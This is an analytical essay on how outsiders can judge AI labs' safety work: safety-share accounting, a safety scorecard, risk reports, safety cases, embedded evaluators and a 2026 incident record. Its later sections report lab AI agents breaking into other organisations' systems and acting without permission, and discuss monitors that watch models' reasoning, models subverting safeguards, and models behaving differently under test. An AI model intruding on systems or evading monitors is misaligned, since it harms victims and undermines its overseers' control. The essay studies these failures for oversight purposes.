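The rule would be hard to enforce. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research, of which 10 are safety, 25 are joint work and 65 are capabilities. Counting the joint work as capabilities gives a safety share of 10%, which breaks the rule, but the lab can comply without changing its research by counting the joint work as safety, which raises the share to 35%. It would be very hard to prove that the lab was lying, because much of the joint work does make models safer. The lab could also reclassify some capabilities research as product engineering, which would shrink the budget on which the rule is based.

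A stricter rule could count all joint work as capabilities, but this would discourage some useful work. A lab that had to find 23 more units of pure safety research might take them from training its agents to report honestly on their own work. That training is joint work, so it would no longer help the lab comply.

A lab can also comply honestly in more than one way. If it spends 10 units of effort on safety and 90 on capabilities, it can raise the safety share to a third by increasing safety to 45 or by cutting capabilities to 20. The cut would slow the lab down dramatically. The increase wouldn't slow it down at all, but would require far more good safety researchers than the lab could quickly hire. Both changes satisfy the rule, although their effects on risk could be very different.

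A required minimum safety share would still have some value, even if badly measured, because it would force labs to publish a breakdown of their research and defend it. Companies similarly stretch the definition of research to claim tax credits, and governments have responded with audits and detailed guidance more often than by dropping the credits. A minimum would probably lead labs to do modestly more real safety work, though the amount of work they describe as safety would grow much more.

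### Watching one lab over time

Many of the problems with comparing labs disappear if people follow a single lab and count the same way each time. Suppose a web search finds 60 of a lab's 120 safety staff. If the safety staff grows to 180 and the search still finds half of them, it will find 90. Both counts are too low, but the 50% increase is correct. Similarly, a lab that always counts joint work as capabilities will understate its safety share every year, but the trend will still be informative if the amount of joint work doesn't change much.

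This fails if the method starts to miss more than it used to, as happened when Anthropic put safety posts on a blog that Finke's program didn't search. It also fails if the lab changes what it counts as safety, which labs will have many chances to do after the staffing and computing changes of 2026.

According to Mathur, Anthropic moved well over 100 staff to safety work in late 2026, including some of its senior technical leaders. Glass.ai had found only 119 safety staff at the company earlier in the year, so this looks like a clear increase, and a big one even if that count missed half of them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post listed the transfers among several sacrifices Anthropic was making besides delaying its next model.

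How much Anthropic gave up by moving these people depends partly on the timing, though. It moved them while it was postponing pre-training, when its pre-training staff presumably had less urgent work than usual. How long they stay also matters. A hundred people who spend six weeks on safety contribute about 11 or 12 years of work in total, but if they stay permanently, they contribute 100 years every year. A count in the spring of 2027, once the next model is in training, would therefore be more informative than one taken during the delay.

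Their work is also varied. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is useful but closer to maintenance than research. Amodei said that AI tools were finding problems on this scale across the industry, so a company with no special interest in safety might have to do the same. Replacing outside software with in-house versions is also a security measure. Improving the training data and reinforcement learning tasks so that models are better aligned is joint work, since it shapes the product customers will buy. Before using major new algorithms in training, Anthropic is also checking whether they are safe and whether people can monitor the resulting models. This is clearly safety work, and it can directly slow capabilities research.

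### Is monitoring safety research?

OpenAI's largest reported increase in 2026 was in computing power. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it expanded the system that monitors its most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system in which one part checks the model's chain of thought and another looks for suspicious patterns inside the model. If either finds something, an automated investigator examines it and can alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff can't rule out a problem in that time.

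OpenAI says this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model rather than adjusting its weights) that it monitors. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but of a much larger amount of computing power. If monitored inference takes 30% of a lab's computing power, the monitoring takes another 6%; if it takes 5%, the monitoring takes another 1%. OpenAI didn't say how much of its computing power it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much the monitoring adds to its safety share.

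Monitoring is mostly an operating cost, like the wages of guards at a bank. It may well prevent another attack, and could do so sooner than any research project. But it doesn't help anyone build a model that wouldn't attempt one unless researchers learn from the alerts.

Counting the system as safety research would also produce the same odd result as counting safeguard classifiers. It covers all training and testing in which OpenAI's strongest models can use tools, so OpenAI could raise its safety spending just by putting more agents to work on its next model. The 20% is more useful as evidence that OpenAI will pay noticeably more to run its most dangerous models, a cost the company says it won't pass on to customers.

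Meanwhile, several senior alignment researchers and OpenAI's head of ethics had left the company, according to an Axios report cited by The Next Web. OpenAI's safety effort could therefore have been rising if measured by computing power, but falling over the same months if measured by experienced staff.

### A safety budget as a shield

Ellen's complaint that safety researchers make a lab look respectable applies most strongly to a team that never hinders the lab's other work. Critics suspect that a lab can give such a team a few per cent of its computing power, advertise the team's papers to deflect questions about everything else, and still release models exactly when it wants. They point out that OpenAI promised its safety researchers enough computing power to make a real difference to its other work, but did not provide it.

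A lab and its safety researchers can both gain when the lab gives them a small share of its chips. Managers hate to miss a release date, but they may hardly notice the loss of 5% of their chips. For safety researchers, 5% of a frontier lab's computing power is far more than they could get anywhere else, and they can do a great deal of good work with it. The lab also gets some good publicity. If the aim is to reduce risk, the fact that the lab gives up little is a poor reason to refuse the chips.

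This reply is right about the value of the research, as long as the research is good. But by its own account, a small share is a weak signal, because a lab would give up 5% for the publicity alone. The critics are also right that the share can't show whether safety staff have any power. A team with 3% of the chips and the authority to stop a release may prevent more harm than one with 15% and no authority. The labs did delay training and releases in 2026, which suggests that by then their safety work was more than a way to deflect criticism.

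Publishing the figure also gives critics something to use against the lab. OpenAI would almost certainly have a better reputation if it had promised 5% and delivered it. Other labs may have learned to promise less, or to make no measurable promises.

### Low figures and high figures

A low share is usually more informative than a high one if the lab has counted generously. If a lab includes all its joint work, monitoring and security staff and still reaches only 2%, safety is not one of its main priorities, although a very large lab could still be doing a lot of safety work in total. A lab that reports 30% on the same basis might be doing excellent research, or it might have relabelled its RLHF team as safety staff.

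With a strict count, a high share is easier to interpret than a low one. A lab that excludes all joint work and still reports 20% has deliberately given up something valuable. A strict 6%, like Anthropic's, could leave out a large amount of useful joint work.

Job applicants and donors don't have to wait for an audit to ask a lab how much computing power its safety researchers used last year, what that figure includes, and whether it was higher or lower the year before. If the lab is growing, they should ask for amounts as well as percentages. They could also ask who decides when a safety team and a product team want the same chips, and how often the safety team gets them. The Superalignment researchers could have answered that last question within a few months of the pledge.

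## What could be measured instead?

Outsiders can also judge an AI company by its safety practices, by the danger its models pose, or by what has already gone wrong. Much more such evidence became public in 2026. A nonprofit graded nine companies, Anthropic published two assessments of its own risks and gave outside researchers desks in its offices, and four labs admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Much of this evidence is a better guide to how careful a lab is than the share of effort it spends on safety, but hardly anyone collected it to find out whether a particular lab's existence makes the world safer.

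### Grading labs on their practices

One of the most detailed scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for each of nine companies. An indicator is a specific practice or result, such as whether a company lets independent experts test a model before release, or how well its best model scores on a standard safety test.

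The indicators fall into six domains. Risk assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, and current harms covers the damage its products already do. Safety frameworks are a company's written policies for deciding how to handle dangerous models. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and accountability includes protection for whistleblowers, and information sharing includes the company's stance on regulation.

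Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who also works on models of competition between AI developers. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and could decide which indicators within a domain mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

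| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Existential safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

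Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI narrowly dropped from a C+ to a C, scoring 2.28 when a C+ corresponds to 2.3. The institute also criticised the companies near the top, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger levels.

Anthropic did best in information sharing, with a B+, but its D+ for existential safety was the same as OpenAI's. Since the six domains count equally, publishing documents matters as much to the overall grade as having a plan to control superhuman AI. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes might reasonably ignore the overall grade and look at the last column, where the three leading labs have nearly the same grade and everyone else fails.

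None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on safety or how many people it employs to work on it. However, the experts slightly raised the safety-framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for having dedicated safety teams. The institute's survey also asked companies to list their technical safety teams and the number of full-time researchers and engineers in each. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". A lab could therefore probably halve its safety team without lowering its grade, unless its tests or published research visibly got worse.

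The grades are easier to check than a safety share, because most of the evidence is public and the institute reproduces it. But a company can fairly easily improve its grade without making anything safer. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little. A company that writes up a policy it already follows may get a better grade, although its models are as dangerous as before. The experts do try to consider more than written policies. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A more capable model may also raise a company's grade for current harms, because part of that grade comes from safety benchmarks, many of which mostly track general capability.

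A bigger problem with using the index to judge net effect is that its grades don't account for how capable a lab's models are. A careless lab with a weak model may add less risk than a fairly careful lab with the strongest model. DeepSeek, for example, got an F although it had no model among the world's ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade.

A few indicators concern effects outside the company, such as whether it supports independent safety research. One expert also wrote that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which is a claim about its influence on competitors. But none of the 37 indicators measures how much a company speeds up the others, so a lab could double its pace and speed up the whole field without its grade changing.

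Small differences in the grades are also hard to interpret. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and not all seven experts graded every domain, so readers can't see whether they largely agreed that Anthropic deserved 0.38 points more than OpenAI.

SaferAI, the nonprofit that gave Anthropic 35 out of 100 in 2025, updated its ratings in July 2026. These are narrower than the index because they cover only the safety frameworks that companies publish. They are also not fully independent of it, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of the index's six domains, although the institute's own experts chose the grades. If the two organisations rank companies in the same order, that is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

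### Risk reports and safety cases

In a risk report, a lab describes its precautions and estimates the danger from its own models. Anthropic's second, published in August 2026, covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic assessed four ways AI might cause a catastrophe. It raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It kept its rating for automated R&D at "low" but was less sure of it than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

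Measuring the share of effort spent on safety couldn't have revealed the gap in the classifiers, because the people who built and ran them would have counted as safety staff for all eleven months.

Anthropic assessed both absolute risk and marginal risk, a choice thezvi approved of in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Absolute risk is the chance that the lab's models cause a catastrophe. Marginal risk is the part of that chance that exists only because of this lab, given that other developers also have powerful models. Marginal risk differs from net effect because it leaves out the lab's effect on those other developers.

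Suppose a lab's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. In three quarters of those cases, somebody else's model would have caused the same catastrophe anyway, so the marginal risk is 0.5%. The other labs' models add another 10%. If competition from this lab has made the others hurry, and their risk would otherwise have been 8%, the lab's net effect is about +2.5 percentage points. If the others have instead copied its safeguards, and their risk would otherwise have been 13%, its net effect is about −2.5 points. The lab would report the same 2% and 0.5% in both cases.

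A lab that writes its own report also chooses which threats the report covers. thezvi found it odd that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of its main threat models, although he understood the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but thezvi noted that it had not done so.

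METR has nevertheless checked parts of both reports, with Anthropic's cooperation. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was poor evidence about overall risk because of problems such as its sample size and wording.

The August report did better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made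 its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, so it matters whether the speed-up is 1.9 times or 2.1 times.

In its public report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version it showed METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Anyone who read only the public version would have come away too confident that the speed-up was below two, although the public statement wasn't false.

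More measurement might not have settled the question. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Because that interval includes two, a lab could honestly report being above or below a threshold of two.

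Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because publishing the details might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

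If McCandlish is right, publishing everything would make Anthropic's net effect worse. This argument puts outsiders in a difficult position, because a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its research. It also means the public knows least about the speed of research, one of the main things it would need to know to estimate a lab's net effect.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. OpenAI prepares safety cases for its models, and in November 2026 it began a series of outside assessments, covering training and internal use, that are meant to complement them. One of the assessors is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims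 that it will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into trying.
- Models have not tried during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Listing the claims separately makes the weak one easier to find. For instance, if monitors couldn't detect a model's reasoning about subversion, the fact that nobody had seen the model try it would mean much less. A reviewer can directly test whether monitors detect such reasoning, which is more productive than arguing about whether a risk is "low" or "very low".

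But a safety case normally covers one developer's system. Several labs could each write a sound safety case for its current model while the field as a whole becomes more dangerous, because the labs are racing one another towards models that nobody knows how to make safe.

A single assessment of several labs comes closer to covering the field. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, which allows a fairer comparison than four reports the companies wrote themselves. Even so, adding up the four risks would give only the risk in the world as it is. Finding one lab's net effect would still require estimating what the other three would be doing without it.

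### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm while a lab is still using it internally, for example by corrupting its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which a test of the model alone can't show. Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

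Apollo points out that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. In the spring, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished testing its latest model only after many teams inside the company were already using it.

In September, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. He wanted them to check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Altman promised to match this at OpenAI.

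Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October, when it gave six METR researchers company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that this is the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has the highest level, though Anthropic has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

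OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a separate project. Apollo accepted much narrower terms than METR did at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Information | As for Anthropic's own risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
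| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Authorised staff, chosen by OpenAI |
| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can keep supporting evidence private |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo Research simply because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). It can still do so for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

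thezvi welcomed the four projects but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is narrower than the broad survey it had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inside of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compared this to contract work. Transluce's first project lasts six weeks and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

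Mikita Balesni, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access just before he left. He asked his colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI did admit the auditors voluntarily, though, and they are respected organisations with useful questions to investigate. Transluce also hopes to return early in 2027 to study how test results affect decisions to release a model, which could reveal more about OpenAI's priorities than the share of effort it spends on safety does.

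Six METR researchers may be too few, even with very good access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says they will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell notes that big banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. About 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at once, or some 5,000 for each METR researcher.

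Evaluators also need to be independent of the labs. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though labs give it free access to their models. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed METR and two government bodies as evaluators with no financial ties to it. It listed Apollo only among those with no role in its governance. A paid evaluator can still do honest work, as accountants usually do, but a lab may prefer to rehire one whose reports are less critical.

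It is too early to know how well any of this works. METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research came from an 11-week study that began before Amodei's promise, and McCandlish described the study and the promise as separate. The study does show that evaluators with good access can find things the public didn't know.

Embedded evaluators could also check the safety share. They could compare Anthropic's figure of 6% with the computing records for several ordinary weeks and see how the company classified its joint work. They might then tell the public whether the figure was fair without revealing how many chips Anthropic has.

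An evaluator inside one lab still sees mostly that lab. But METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it studied Google and Meta earlier in the year. It might notice that one lab had moved up a training run because of a competitor's release, or had copied a competitor's safeguard. No other measure captures these effects. To report them, METR would need permission to combine what it learned at different companies, and the labs have commercial reasons to refuse.

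### The incident record of 2026

Outsiders can count what has already gone wrong instead of estimating what might. The table combines KTVU's dated list of the labs' break-ins with the grades from the AI Safety Index.

| Lab | Organisations affected | How the public found out | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One, Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | C |
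| Anthropic | Three | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result | C+ |
| Meta | One | Meta disclosed it and blamed an error in the set-up of an outside firm's test | D+ |
| Google | Three | Google disclosed cases from May in September, after a newspaper's inquiry | C |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | None listed | | F |

Read naively, this table suggests that the labs with the worst safety practices have the best safety records. Anthropic has the highest grade and, with Google, the most victims, while the three labs that failed have none. A more likely explanation is that nobody has looked as hard at the labs that failed, or that they haven't published what they found. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on three things:

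disclosed incidents = actual incidents × fraction found × fraction disclosed

Suppose one lab has 10 incidents in a year, finds 80% of them and discloses all of those it finds. Another has 40, finds 10% of them and discloses half of those. The public would hear of eight incidents at the first lab and two at the second, although the second had four times as many. If the first lab then improved its monitoring and found all 10, its public record would look even worse.

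The number of incidents a lab discloses also depends on how it uses its models. A lab has more opportunities for something to go wrong if it runs more agents or tests their hacking skills more often. Several of these break-ins happened during such tests. A lab that never ran the tests would avoid those incidents but know less about what its models could do.

The number of incidents also depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Anthropic's July announcement concerned three organisations. But Business Today reports that in August, Anthropic's monitoring systems sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers and blocked about one in 47,000 of its research and engineering agents' decisions. Since the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, the systems must have blocked over 20,000. Some of these were presumably false alarms, and most of the rest were probably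 minor. Still, a defender could say that Anthropic had three incidents in a year, and a critic could say that it had thousands in a month.

California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure should be treated with caution because it comes from one side of a lawsuit. It also shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's three, because nobody has searched Anthropic's records for the same things. It can even be hard to tell whose agent was responsible. In September, Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It noted that the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute them to the company.

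The scorecard couldn't take most of this into account, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before any of the four labs had made its disclosure. Google's agents had already broken into three companies by then, but the experts who gave Google a C had no way of knowing. The institute had just added an indicator for major incidents, which covers how a company responds as well as what happened. This should help, because experts can give a lab credit for finding its own mistakes. They gave Alibaba Cloud some such credit after its agents acted without permission. But the indicator relies on public reports, so a company that hides an incident well will still do better than one that admits it.

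The counts would be more comparable if all labs had the same duty to report incidents. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no disclosure rule covers most information about automated AI research inside labs. They discuss the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those that involve only internal use. A lab could still fail to notice an incident, so the law would work best if every lab also had to search its past records in the same way. Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs is a reasonable model for such a search.

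Even a complete and accurate record of incidents would be an uncertain guide to the risk of a catastrophe, which is the danger that worries people most. The break-ins of 2026 caused little lasting damage. A lab with many small incidents might have excellent protection against a large one, or it might be close to disaster. Many small failures are a bad sign in most industries, but AI has had no catastrophes that researchers could use to check whether the same is true there.

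Incidents can also make the field safer. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the same thing had happened to it. OpenAI's failure may therefore have caused some of the caution that other labs showed that autumn. It would be odd to praise OpenAI for this, but a complete estimate of its net effect on risk would have to include it.

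### Comparing the measures

None of these measures, including the safety share, does well on all of the tests in the table.

| Measure | Can outsiders check it? | Is it hard to game? | Does it cover effects on other labs? | Is it available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | Hardly, without access to staff and computing records | No, because a lab can reclassify joint work | No | Roughly, from outside estimates and one week of Anthropic's computing data |
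| Scorecard | Mostly, because the evidence is largely public | Partly, since publishing more can raise a grade | Slightly, through policy and support for outside research | Yes, for nine companies |
| Risk report | Partly, if an evaluator sees the full version | Partly, since the lab chooses the threats and the wording | No, although marginal risk takes other labs' models into account | Yes, from Anthropic, and from METR for four labs in early 2026 |
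| Safety case | Only with access to the evidence | Partly, since each claim can be tested | No | To a limited extent, for OpenAI's chosen assessors |
| Embedded evaluators | Indirectly, by trusting the evaluators | Fairly, if the access is broad and the evaluators are independent | Not yet, but they could if one group worked at several labs | At Anthropic, with narrower pilots at OpenAI |
| Incident record | Partly, when victims or journalists find out | No, because a lab can search less or stay silent | No | Yes, but very incomplete |

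Risk reports from every frontier lab would come closest to measuring net effect, if they followed a common standard and were checked by evaluators who were each embedded at several labs. The evaluators would also need each lab's full incident logs, so that a lab gained nothing by searching less carefully. The reports could provide the marginal risk, which was 0.5% in the earlier example. Only people who see inside the other labs could estimate the change in risk there, which was the larger part of the net effect in both versions of that example.

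METR is better placed than anyone else to try to estimate a lab's net effect on AI risk. It would have to use the same method at each lab, as it did in its report on four companies early in the year, and then examine how each lab had responded to the others. It would still have to guess what the industry would look like if one of the labs had never existed, but it could replace some of the guesswork with evidence, such as whether OpenAI's research sped up before or after it saw Anthropic's results.

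Labs that give outsiders no access would be left out. xAI didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and DeepSeek has no published safety framework. For both labs, outsiders still have little information besides a scorecard and incidents that other people report.
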